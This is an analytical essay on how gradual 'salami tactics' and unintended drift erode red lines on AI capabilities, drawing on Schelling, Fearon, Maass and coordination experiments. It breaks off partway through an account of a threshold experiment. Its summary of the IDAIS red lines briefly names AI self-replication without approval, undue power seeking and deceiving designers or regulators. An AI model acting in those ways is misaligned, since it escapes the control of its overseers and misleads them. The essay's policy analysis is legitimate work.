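# Salami tactics and the gradual erosion of red lines on AI capabilities

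## What a red line is, and why Schelling thought small steps defeat it

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling uses the example of a child to explain how limits fail. The parents tell the child not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, which does not quite count as being "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, and he is no wetter than before. Then he wades about at the same depth, then a little deeper, and argues that since he goes back and forth it all averages out. No step is much worse than what his parents have just allowed, but before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

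Limits on artificial intelligence have the same problem. Governments, scientists and AI companies have proposed many of them, and some are numbers, such as an amount of computation, a test score, or the hours of work a system can do by itself. AI systems advance along these scales a little at a time, so a system that has just reached a limit looks much like one just below it.

A red line is a limit whose crossing is supposed to trigger a strong response announced in advance. The responder may be a government, a group of states, a regulator or the AI developer itself. A limit with no promised response is only a threshold, meaning a set value on a scale.

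### Salami tactics

The name for the child's method comes from Hungarian politics. In the late 1940s the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his domestic rivals by inciting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami", as Maass recounts in *Salami Tactics* (2021). Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, in which each superpower gradually encroached on the other's sphere of influence.

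Maass has since defined salami tactics more narrowly. His definition requires a lasting rivalry and a fait accompli, which is a deliberate change to the status quo without the other side's consent. The change must be small enough that the aggressor does not expect major retaliation, and there must be a prospect of repeating it. A defender who only wanted to keep the status quo must then either start a confrontation or accept the loss, a choice that Maass and others have modeled formally.

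Schelling's explanation begins with the fact that nobody can define a commitment in exact detail. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers from the other side wander across its border. So every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and that threshold is itself unclear. An opponent can test it by stopping a convoy or flying over the border, ready to call it an accident if anyone protests. If nobody does, he continues or does it on a larger scale, with the earlier incident as a precedent. Where there is "no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression and a major affront", he can keep increasing the intrusion without ever presenting the single dramatic challenge that the commitment was about.

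Schelling thought small steps tend to defeat red lines, but he wrote that "salami tactics do not always work." The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time before it went further than the United States would tolerate. He thought the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. He also suggested a partial remedy for a country that cannot define its commitments precisely, which is to have a reputation for sometimes reacting, unpredictably, when it doesn't need to. He compared this to setting an occasional booby trap, which can partly serve the purpose of a tripwire.

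### "No gas" and "some gas"

If small steps succeed because nothing separates one from the next, a limit set at a visible break should hold better. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post made up of long extracts from *Arms and Influence*, includes Schelling's comparison of two possible rules about poison gas in the Second World War, "some gas" and "no gas". "Some gas" leaves open how much could be used and where, whether only against soldiers, and whether only by the defending side or only after a warning. Schelling allowed that some of these rules might have made sense, but each side could only guess which of them the other would propose, while "no gas" was clear to both. He applied the same test to nuclear weapons. If ten bombs are acceptable, it is hard to explain why eleven are not, and an army that may drop one on a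 uniquely important bridge will soon find a second target almost as important.

Schelling (1960) had already argued, in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* on nuclear weapons and limited war, that a limit in war has authority because each side expects the other to observe it. Those expectations can attach to a tradition or a symbol as well as to a physical fact. He was answering people who held that a small, accurate nuclear weapon is just another form of artillery. He agreed that the technical differences no longer gave much basis for treating nuclear weapons as special, but denied that this settled the matter. Similarly, the land a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border differs little from the land a hundred miles south, yet the border works as a stopping place because both armies know where it is and neither can think of another line so obvious.

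Two enemies who want to permit some nuclear weapons and forbid others could technically draw the line anywhere, because the weapons come in a nearly continuous range of sizes and uses. The difficulty is that no point on the range is a better place for the line than the point beside it. Schelling concluded that limits of this kind "have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". He added that easy detection was only part of the reason. Breaching a discrete limit is an overt and dramatic act that leaves both sides facing the chance that they will not find another place to stop, and the opponent knows what it concedes if it does nothing.

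He then proposed a test in which several people, without consulting each other, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict size, targets, frequency, who may use the weapons, or whether a warning must come first. They may also write "no limits at all" or "no nuclear weapons at all". They win a prize only if everybody writes the same limit. The merit of a limit does not count, so each player should simply try to guess what the others will write. Schelling predicted that players who chose simple, all-or-none limits would match others, while those who chose anything more elaborate would find few matches or none.

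In the appendix this is a thought experiment. Schelling reports no results from it, and he says it does not prove which limits have stability and authority. His caution is justified, because his players want only to match, while real enemies also care which limit hurts them more. The game also ends when the players have picked a limit, which is when erosion begins. The experiment does give him a usable meaning for "obvious". A focal point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious, and one can check whether a proposed limit is a focal point by asking people to match on it.

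Schelling also thought that even a difference in kind has to be maintained. A government that wanted to weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives, he suggested, could use nuclear ones for earth-moving projects in poor countries until people got used to them. One that wanted to strengthen it could negotiate a test ban, or merely discuss one at length. After a first use in war, he argued, neither side could count on the old restraint in the next war. So a limit based on a difference in kind is harder to erode gradually than a numerical limit, but it risks collapsing all at once.

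### Limits that nobody had to guess

Schelling's argument, often cited against numerical limits, concerns limits that enemies find tacitly, by watching what the other does in the middle of a conflict. People who cite him often leave out this condition. Tacit bargaining leaves little room for detail, so the proposals have to be simple. When the parties can talk, however, he thought they could agree on more complicated limits. In passages reprinted by Isegoria, he says that negotiators with plenty of time and legal help could have settled on a line across Korea "almost anywhere", however crooked, and whether or not it followed a landmark. He also points to the detailed rules on prisoners, open cities and the marking of hospital roofs that governments had worked out before the Second World War. Bitter enemies kept to them to a remarkable extent, mostly out of an interest in reciprocity.

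Schelling's argument therefore does not apply to a number written into a treaty or statute, because the parties can read where the line is and do not have to guess.

The child's parents also told him the rule in plain words, but he got around it because they had not said whether feet count. A negotiated text tells everybody where the limit lies, but it does not make a slight excess feel like an emergency or oblige the responder to accept the burden of responding. The example also shows that a limit can sound like a difference in kind and still have degrees hidden in it. "In the water" sounds like a condition that is either met or not, but a child sitting on the bank with his feet in the water partly meets it.

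### What limits on AI measure

Proposals to limit AI often use three scales: training compute, benchmark scores and autonomy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can estimate it before training starts. Benchmark scores record how many tasks in a fixed test a model gets right, so they measure ability more directly than compute does, but only ability on that test. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human.

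All three are proxies. The number of multiplications matters only because it stands in for a danger that is harder to measure, such as help with building a biological weapon. A limit on a proxy can fail even if everybody obeys it, because the proxy may stop tracking the danger.

What a limit forbids also matters. A limit on capability concerns what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. AI developers set such limits in published policies called safety frameworks, where they name capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and say what they will do on reaching them. A limit on use concerns what people do with a system. For example, a ban on mass surveillance binds a police force even if it owns software capable of it. A limit on behaviour concerns what the system itself does, such as whether it breaks into a computer without being told to. The World Economic Forum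 (2025) describes behavioural red lines this way and gives unauthorised self-replication as an example.

Each sort of red line calls for different evidence. A responder needs tests to show that a system has a capability, and knowledge of someone's conduct to show how the system was used. To show how the system behaved, the responder needs a record of what it did, and the harm may already have happened by the time that record exists.

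### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has five red lines. On the second day they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

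| Subject | What no AI system should do | Where degrees come in |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | How much human help amounts to "assistance" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" |
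| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "Serious", and how autonomous the attack was |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

The researchers phrased all five red lines as flat prohibitions, but four of them depend on an adverb or adjective of degree. The line on replication comes closest to a yes-or-no limit, since a person either approved it or did not. For the others, somebody has to decide how much is too much, which leaves room for the small steps Schelling described.

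Their enforcement plan again relies on scales. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but gave no numbers. They also wanted countries to make access to their markets conditional on rules that meet a global standard, as verified by an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Loss of market access is the closest thing in the text to a promised response.

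The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. More than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science). The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

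The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It offers examples in two groups. Those on use would forbid:

- handing decisions about nuclear launch to AI,
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control,
- social scoring and mass surveillance,
- AI that passes itself off as a human being,
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children,
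- mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts.

The examples on behaviour cover self-replication without human authorisation, help with weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and any system that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of it. The organisers explain "behaviours" as what AI systems *can do*, so the term does not separate behaviour from capability. A ban on deploying systems that help with weapons of mass destruction is largely a limit on capability, so somebody has to measure that capability.

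The campaign's definition has a larger gap. It describes red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, but attaches no response to them. For enforcement, the organisers suggest some combination of a treaty, national regulators with power to license and punish, and an international body to verify compliance. None of these yet covers the whole list, so most of the items are proposals for red lines. The organisers also quote a commitment from OpenAI's safety framework that fits the full definition better. OpenAI says it will halt further development above a critical level of ability in cyber-offence until it has specified adequate safeguards. That commitment has a limit, a response and a responder, although the responder is also the company whose work would stop.

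### Slicing and drift

Rákosi wanted to destroy his rivals and Schelling's child wanted to swim, but much of the movement past limits on AI is unintended. For example, a developer trains a somewhat larger model because customers will pay for a better one, and the model exceeds a threshold that a legislator set two years earlier. Slicing is a deliberate advance in steps, each too small to provoke the response that the whole advance would provoke. Drift is gradual movement past a limit that nobody is trying to defeat, and it can go as far as slicing.

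Maass's definition helps distinguish the two because it requires a rival and a deliberate change at the rival's expense. It does not require a master plan, so a state that takes one slice, sees that nothing happens and only then thinks of a second is still using salami tactics. AI companies are mostly rivals of one another, and a company racing a competitor past a threshold may not be thinking about the responder at all.

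Deliberate salami tactics and unintentional drift feel alike to the responder at each step, because the latest increment looks too small to fight over. They probably call for different remedies. Schelling's random booby trap works on an opponent who is calculating what he can get away with, but it has much less effect on an engineer who doesn't know the limit exists. A simple measurement that triggers an automatic response might stop drift, because nobody is trying to evade the rule, but a deliberate opponent might just find a way around it.

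It is hard for outsiders to tell deliberate salami tactics from unplanned drift. Schelling observed, in discussing convoys and overflights, that someone skilled at these tactics makes a deliberate violation look like an accident. A company that has quietly decided to exceed a limit has good reason to do the same and call the result drift.

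## How a series of small steps avoids a response

Accepting a small step past a limit can look sensible every time and still end badly, as an illustrative model with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the whole advance would do the responder 100 units of harm, and responding would do it 10, for example through a diplomatic crisis, a long lawsuit or the loss of a useful product. Suppose also that a response always undoes the latest step and prevents any more. If the opponent takes everything in one leap, the responder accepts 10 units of harm to avoid 100. If the opponent instead takes twenty steps of 5 units each, and the responder judges each one alone, it never responds, because each step does less harm than a response would, and it suffers the full 100.

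Part of the trouble is that many responses can't be scaled down. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, suggested dividing the threat to match the steps. Recipients of foreign aid may not believe a donor who threatens to end all aid over misused funds, because ending it would hurt both sides. They are more likely to believe a threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse, especially after the first few cuts. In the model, a response that cost only 2 would be worth making against a single step of 5. But this remedy requires a punishment that can be divided, and a war or an outright ban usually can't be.

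Schelling also saw a problem with vague limits. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter is unpleasant for both sides, so if the limit leaves room for judgment, both have a reason to agree that nobody has crossed it.

### Why not respond to the first step?

A responder that looks ahead would act on the first step if it were confident enough that more were coming. It would accept a loss of 10 at once to avoid losing 100 in total, even though the first step takes only 5. The confidence it needs depends on how big the steps are.

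The smaller the steps, the more certain a responder must be that another will follow before responding is worthwhile. Let h be the size of a step, c the loss from responding, and q the chance, after each step, that another follows. A responder who does nothing loses h now, expects to lose qh at the next step and q²h at the one after, and so on, for a total of about h/(1 − q). (The sum is infinite, although the advance stops at 100, but this matters only if q is very close to 1.) Responding is worthwhile only if that total is more than c, so q must be greater than 1 − h/c. If c is 10, the responder should act against steps of 5 if it thinks another step is more likely than not, but against steps of 1 only if it is more than 90% sure of another.

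The responder could also wait for one more step and then decide. With steps of 5, the responder loses 5 by waiting, plus 10 for a response if another step follows. The expected loss is less than the 10 lost by responding now whenever q is below 0.5, so the threshold is the same.

In *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, Powell (1996) studied this kind of uncertainty using Britain's position in the 1930s. A declining state does not know whether a rising state's aims are limited. If they are limited, the declining state would rather make concessions than fight. If they are unlimited, it would rather fight, and do so early because it is getting weaker. The simple model keeps the cost of responding at 10 however long the responder waits, so it understates the harm of delay for a declining state.

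However, q should not stay fixed, because a responder who has watched nine steps ought to expect a tenth. Suppose the responder starts with no idea of q and estimates it using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that gives (k + 1)/(k + 2) after k follow-up steps. With steps of 1, the estimate passes 0.9 after nine follow-ups, when the responder has lost about 10 of its 100. With steps a tenth as large, it takes about a hundred steps, but the loss is again about 10.

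So small steps alone should not defeat a responder that keeps track of their total effect. It acts once its accumulated losses roughly equal what it would lose by responding. To gain more than that, the opponent has to disrupt the count, perhaps by pausing for a year, switching to a different kind of step, or promising each time that this step is the last. One of the remedies discussed later is a rule that triggers a response at a cumulative total, which settles in advance what the responder will count.

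### How a difference in kind reveals intent

When a small step differs in kind from an open attack, the responder has more trouble inferring intent from that step alone. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) imagines the Soviet Union taking Berlin in slices. It sends military advisers to East Germany, then several tank brigades to train the local forces, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, and finally it closes the corridor to West Berlin. At each step the Americans have to ask whether this is an invasion, and Moscow has an innocent explanation.

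American troops stationed in Europe were supposed to prevent the Soviets from advancing in small steps. They were too few to win a land war against the Red Army, but the Soviets could not get past them without an attack large enough to make their intentions unmistakable. Slantchev compares the troops to plate glass, which an intruder cannot remove a little at a time. If the troops had been killed, the United States would also have found it very hard to do nothing.

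In the model, the troops make the smallest possible violation large. If the loss from a single step exceeds 10, the responder should act whatever it expects to happen next. The troops also raise q, because an opponent who has knowingly attacked an American garrison probably plans to go further. Slantchev thinks the arrangement worked in Europe but not elsewhere.

The information about intent is less useful against drift, because a developer who passes a limit without noticing reveals nothing about its plans. A visible break can still help by giving the responder a large, undeniable event to respond to, but only if passing the limit involves a large change.

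### Other reasons to do nothing

A responder may have a good idea of what is coming and still not act. This table shows how certain the responder must be that another step will follow before a response is worth 10, under several changes to the model.

| Situation | Steps of 5 | Steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The response has an even chance of working | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| There is an even chance that the reported step never happened | 0.75 | 0.95 |
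| Each step brings the responder benefits worth 60% of its harm | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| The responder suffers a fifth of the harm but pays the full cost of responding | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| The response stops one step and has no effect on later ones | Never worth it | Never worth it |

Responding is least worthwhile in the bottom row, where turning back one convoy does nothing to prevent the next. The responder would have to lose 10 twenty times, or 200 in total, to save 100. A far-sighted responder would therefore not turn back even the first convoy.

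The fifth-share row represents a group of responders who wait for each other. If five countries suffer equally from an advance, each has only a fifth of the group's reason to act, but the first to act may bear the whole burden of responding. Each would also prefer that another country respond. A response could therefore be well worth it for the group but not for any single member.

Some responders benefit when capabilities advance. A government may collect taxes from a company it is supposed to restrain, or use its products, and a developer that enforces its own thresholds gains directly from crossing them. If the benefits of each step are as large as its harm, the responder has no reason to object to any single step, even if it would reject the whole series.

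If the opponent can plausibly call the step an accident, as in Schelling's examples, or deny that it happened, a response may be a serious mistake and may look like aggression to everyone else.

The counterargument is that a response can be worth more than the losses it prevents in the dispute at hand. Slantchev explains that a state with a reputation to protect has to count all the future challenges that a failure to act might invite. This works, he says, only if the parties care enough about the future, expect to keep dealing with each other, and believe that conduct in one dispute predicts conduct in another. He thinks these conditions are hard to meet.

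Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, used a series of models to show that a responder with limited resources and many challengers may need to concede in one place to keep enough strength to deter challenges in others. A regulator with a small staff and a dozen companies to watch could be in this position.

### Giving way with full knowledge

In the models so far, the responder hesitates mostly because it is unsure about something. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) showed that the responder may give way even when it knows exactly what its opponent will do.

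In his model, two states divide a territory. In each period, State 1 announces a new division as a fait accompli, and State 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything and the loser disappears. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so each concession makes State 2 weaker the next time. Both states know all this. War harms both, and both care somewhat less about the future than the present.

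There is only one equilibrium, meaning one pair of strategies that neither state would want to depart from at any stage. State 1 takes just enough to leave State 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting, and State 2 accepts. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. State 1 then takes a slice of the same size in every period:

slice = c₂(1 − δ)²

Here c₂ is State 2's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose a war costs State 2 as much as losing the whole territory for one period, so that c₂ is 1, and δ is 0.9. The slice is then 1% of the territory. If State 2 begins with half the territory, it loses all of it in about fifty periods without a war.

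State 2 accepts the slices because it has no better option. If it holds half the territory, a war gives it an even chance of winning all of it or losing everything. On average, war leaves it where it started, minus what it loses by fighting. If it accepts the slices, it loses 1% in the first period, 2% in the second, and so on, but most of those losses come far in the future, which it discounts. State 1 chooses the slices so that State 2's discounted losses, viewed from the first period, add up to almost exactly 1, the same as the loss from fighting.

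Fearon also worked out what would happen if territory had no effect on military strength. With the same numbers, State 1 would take 10% in the first period and stop. When territory does add to strength, State 2 resists more because it sees where concessions lead. State 1 can then take only a tenth as much at a time, but it keeps taking more.

How far the process goes depends on how much each gain improves the odds of winning. If a little territory brings a large military advantage, a state that starts out clearly ahead gradually eliminates the other, or nearly does. If it brings only a small advantage, the state losing territory becomes more willing to fight, because its strength falls more slowly than its territory. With the same costs and discounting, State 1's share settles at 70% if the odds shift half as fast as territory.

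Fearon found that war can happen when small concessions are impossible or have large effects. The territory may be divisible only into large pieces. Or the next piece, such as strategic high ground like the Golan or the far bank of a river, may bring a sudden military advantage. State 1 would like to promise not to exploit the advantage but can't make the promise binding, so State 2 may fight rather than give up anything. War happens only if one state already prefers it to the existing division. Otherwise the status quo can hold, which is what someone drawing a red line would hope for.

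The result supports Schelling's preference for discrete limits, but for a different reason. Schelling thought a discrete limit holds because both sides expect it to. In Fearon's model, it either holds or leads to a war because the next step changes too much at once.

### Maass's five conditions and the loss of Florida

The states in Fearon's model know each other's plans, but real states often have to guess. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass allows the two sides to disagree about how many more steps are coming. The rival accepts a fait accompli if retaliating would harm it by more than v(i + x), where i is the influence it has just lost, x is what it fears losing later, and v is the probability that retaliation would reverse the change. If retaliation always works (v = 1), this is the same as comparing c with h/(1 − q).

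Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics more attractive:

- retaliation would cost the rival a lot,
- the rival would probably fail to reverse the change,
- the step itself is cheap,
- the rival does not much fear further steps,
- the state taking the step expects further gains.

He illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 Spain was in a civil war, rebellions were spreading through its empire, and it held Florida with a few poorly defended forts. President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the area. In 1812 another of his agents, George Mathews, took Amelia Island, off the Atlantic coast, with 79 men. When Britain protested, Madison disowned Mathews but told the governor of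 Georgia not to make the men return what they had taken. Mobile surrendered without a fight the following year.

In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida to fight the Seminoles and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President James Monroe rebuked him for exceeding his orders, which convinced the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that Jackson had acted alone. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams meanwhile warned Onís that unless they reached an agreement soon, Spain would have no Florida left to give, and Spain ceded the territory in 1819.

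Spain had hoped for help from the other European powers. Britain, whose navy gave it the decisive voice on the Americas, preferred to press Spain for trade concessions, and in October 1818 it secured an agreement among the powers to refuse Spain military aid. Spain did see that the United States might later try to take more territory. Its main demand in the negotiations was a clear boundary with Spanish Mexico. Adams agreed to one, but six years later he told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving it.

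Maass chose the case partly because it fits the five conditions very well, so it can show how the mechanism works but not how often a state in the same position is caught in time. He also cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat. This suggests that single steps are common, but it doesn't show how many of them belonged to a series.

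### Where the model fits AI badly

One part of the theory probably applies quite well to AI. Fearon thought his problem could also arise between firms, because a firm with a larger market share does better in a price war. Similarly, a developer that passes one limit may earn money and win customers who would object if a government took the product away. The cost of responding then rises with each step. If the cost has doubled to 20 by the tenth step, the responder needs to be 75% sure of an eleventh to justify responding, up from 50% at the start.

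Other parts of Fearon's and Maass's models fit AI less well, beginning with the number of challengers. Both models have one, and Fearon cautions that including more than two states could bring in complicated coalitions. AI has many developers advancing at once. If five of them each have a 30% chance of taking the next step in some period, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 83%. Another step is likely whatever any one developer intends, so the responder hardly needs to worry about intentions. But stopping one company leaves four others, so the responder has to either restrain all five, which is harder and may require foreign governments to cooperate, or accept a response that delays the advance only briefly.

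The steps also bring benefits. Maass assumes a zero-sum rivalry, in which anything one side gains the other loses, but a more capable AI system may help doctors, programmers and the responder itself, so allowing a step may be the right decision. The harm may also be spread very unevenly across the steps. Suppose each of the first nineteen steps brings a net benefit of 2, and the twentieth does damage of 138. The twenty steps together still do a net harm of 100, but the only reason to oppose the first nineteen is what comes after them. Keeping count does not help here, because the earlier steps give no warning, so the responder has to recognise the twentieth step before somebody takes it.

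A capability is also hard to reverse once people know how to produce it. Spain could in principle have recovered its forts, but a government can't make researchers forget a method. It can order a company to withdraw a model, but it may not be able to recover copies that have already spread. If a response can only prevent future steps, the test in the simple model becomes stricter. The responder must be 67% sure of another step of 5, up from 50%, and 91% sure of another step of 1. In Maass's terms the chance of reversal is close to zero, so retaliation serves mainly as punishment, which a state may accept if it wants the gain enough. He thinks Russia did so when it annexed Crimea in 2014, probably expecting sanctions.

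This is less of a problem for limits on use, because a police force, for example, can switch off a surveillance system. For a limit on capability, the best time to respond is before the step is taken, when there is the least evidence that anything is wrong.

In the model, the responder also knows that the whole advance would cause a loss of 100, but nobody has such a figure for AI. If a government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of that loss, and otherwise none, its expected loss is 10. Responding would then gain it nothing on average, even if the entire advance came in one leap. Some governments that let small steps pass may be in this position, and for them the size of the steps makes no difference.

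## Experiments on clear and blurred thresholds

Economists have run many games like Schelling's matching exercise, but with subjects like flowers and skyscrapers instead of limits on nuclear weapons. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put open questions to two groups of about ninety students. One group answered however they liked, while the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. When asked for any positive number, about 11% of the students answering freely wrote 7, their most common answer, while about 40% of those trying to match wrote 1.

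The students who wrote 1 were probably looking for a focal point rather than naming a favourite. Still, if 40% of players write 1, two players picked at random will both write it only 16% of the time. These players also had no reason to prefer one number over another, whereas the parties to a real limit usually do.

### When the players want different things

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when the players' interests differ slightly. They told people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to go to either the Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if both went to the same building. Of 60 people, 90% chose the Sears Tower. In another version, one player would get an extra dollar if they met at the Sears Tower, and the other would get it if they met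 at the AT&T Building. Only 60% of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. If both players choose at those rates, the chance that they meet falls from 82% to 52%, close to the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

Players in the skyscraper game weren't paid, but students played another game for money, whose instructions are in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix. Each student chose X or Y. When a match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. When a match on X paid one player $5 and the other $6, and a match on Y reversed those amounts, most players chose the letter that paid them the extra dollar, and the match rate fell to 46%.

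In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether people take more care when they have more to lose. In the experiment, 288 students at the University of East Anglia each chose once between the letters A and B.

| Payment for a match | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|
| 50p each | 75% |
| £5 each | 72% |
| £15 each | 96% |
| 50p for one, 60p for the other | 50% |
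| £5 for one, £6 for the other | 50% |
| £15 for one, £18 for the other | 50% |

Higher stakes made the focal point much stronger when the payments were equal but had no effect when they were unequal. When the payments were unequal, the difference between them grew with the stakes, so the players also had more to disagree about. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the danger of advanced AI will lead rival governments or companies to settle on the most obvious limit. Each will still prefer a limit that hurts its rivals more, even if the danger is enormous.

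Real conditions often favor focal points more than the experiments did. The players chose once, without communicating, and A's coming before B was only a weak reason to pick it. Schelling's two armies had known for years where the Soviet-Iranian border was, and each could watch what the other did there.

### What a round number can do

Some laws set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators could instead choose a nearby number, such as 8.3 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26, but they would struggle to explain why they had not chosen a slightly different one. A round number avoids that argument and is easier to remember.

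But 10^25 is as round as 10^26, so roundness is no reason for a legislature to choose one over the other, and legislators have used both. Roundness also depends on how people write numbers. In binary, powers of two are the round numbers, and the one nearest to 10^26 is 2^86, or about 7.7 × 10^25. A company whose next model will use 1.2 × 10^26 operations may argue for a threshold of 2 × 10^26 because its model would fall below it. The company is then in the same position as the player who gets the extra dollar for choosing Y.

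A round number also doesn't mark any real difference between the two sides of the line. Training runs of 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 operations differ by about 2%, and nobody would expect the second model to be dangerous if the first was not. A round number can help people agree on a limit, but it gives them little help in defending it, because when a developer goes slightly over, the responder can point to the number but not to any new harm.

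Writing an arbitrary number into law may give it some authority, even apart from any penalty. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* reports two experiments in which legal rules became focal points. In one, people negotiating a contract coordinated around the default rule, which applies unless the parties agree on something else. The effect should be strongest on companies that mainly want to do what the others are doing, and weaker on one that expects to gain by exceeding the number.

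### Knowing where the danger begins

Other experiments gave people a threshold with real consequences. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each had twenty poker chips, ten worth 10 cents and ten worth €1, and could keep them or give them to a common project. Every chip given paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group gave too few chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

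Some groups knew that the threshold for avoiding the loss was exactly 150 chips. They gave 151 on average, and eight out of ten avoided the loss. Others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every number in the range equally likely. They gave 77 on average. Nine of these ten groups gave too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance but also failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten avoided it.

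The groups that faced a range also proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, 166 chips against 152, but 82% of their members gave less than they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold was 150, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Only two groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one person gave far less than promised.

All the players would have done better by cooperating, even with the wide range. If everybody had given everything, the group would certainly have been safe and each member would have finished the game with €10. If nobody had given anything, each would have lost €4. (These figures leave out a €20 fee for taking part.)

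When the threshold could be anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, who also receives the 5 cents that everybody gets. An expensive chip costs €1, so each player would rather somebody else gave it. When the threshold is known, the last chip needed is worth the full €15.

This arithmetic also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip is worth giving only if the range is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They recruited 300 more students, gave them narrower ranges, and compared the results with those from two of the earlier treatments.

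| What the group knew about the threshold | Average chips given | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold was somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of safety. Widening the range by ten chips, to between 140 and 160, was enough to make cooperation fail. No group gave even the 140 chips needed for any chance of safety.

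These results do not support the simplest version of Schelling's argument, in which a number on a continuous scale makes a bad limit. The scale here was a count of identical chips, and the groups that knew the number mostly reached it. The consequence changed in kind at 150, and that seems to have mattered more than whether the number was obvious. A target of 150 divides evenly into 15 chips for each of ten players, which was the most common contribution. When the range was 145 to 155, a group could be sure of safety only with 155 chips, which ten people can't split evenly, yet these groups gave just as much.

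A compute threshold usually sets a clear legal limit without anyone knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same problem in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments agreed to limit global warming to 2 °C although the temperature at which warming becomes catastrophic was uncertain. The emission cuts they pledged virtually guaranteed that they would miss the target. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment offers one explanation for the inadequate pledges, although countries have plenty of other reasons for not cutting emissions.

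### When the warning comes late

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for real only once, and the uncertainty never changed. A more realistic game would let people act over time and learn more about the danger as they got closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports such a game, played at the University of Western Australia by 240 people in groups of six. Each player received $40 and could pay in $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total payments ended below the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

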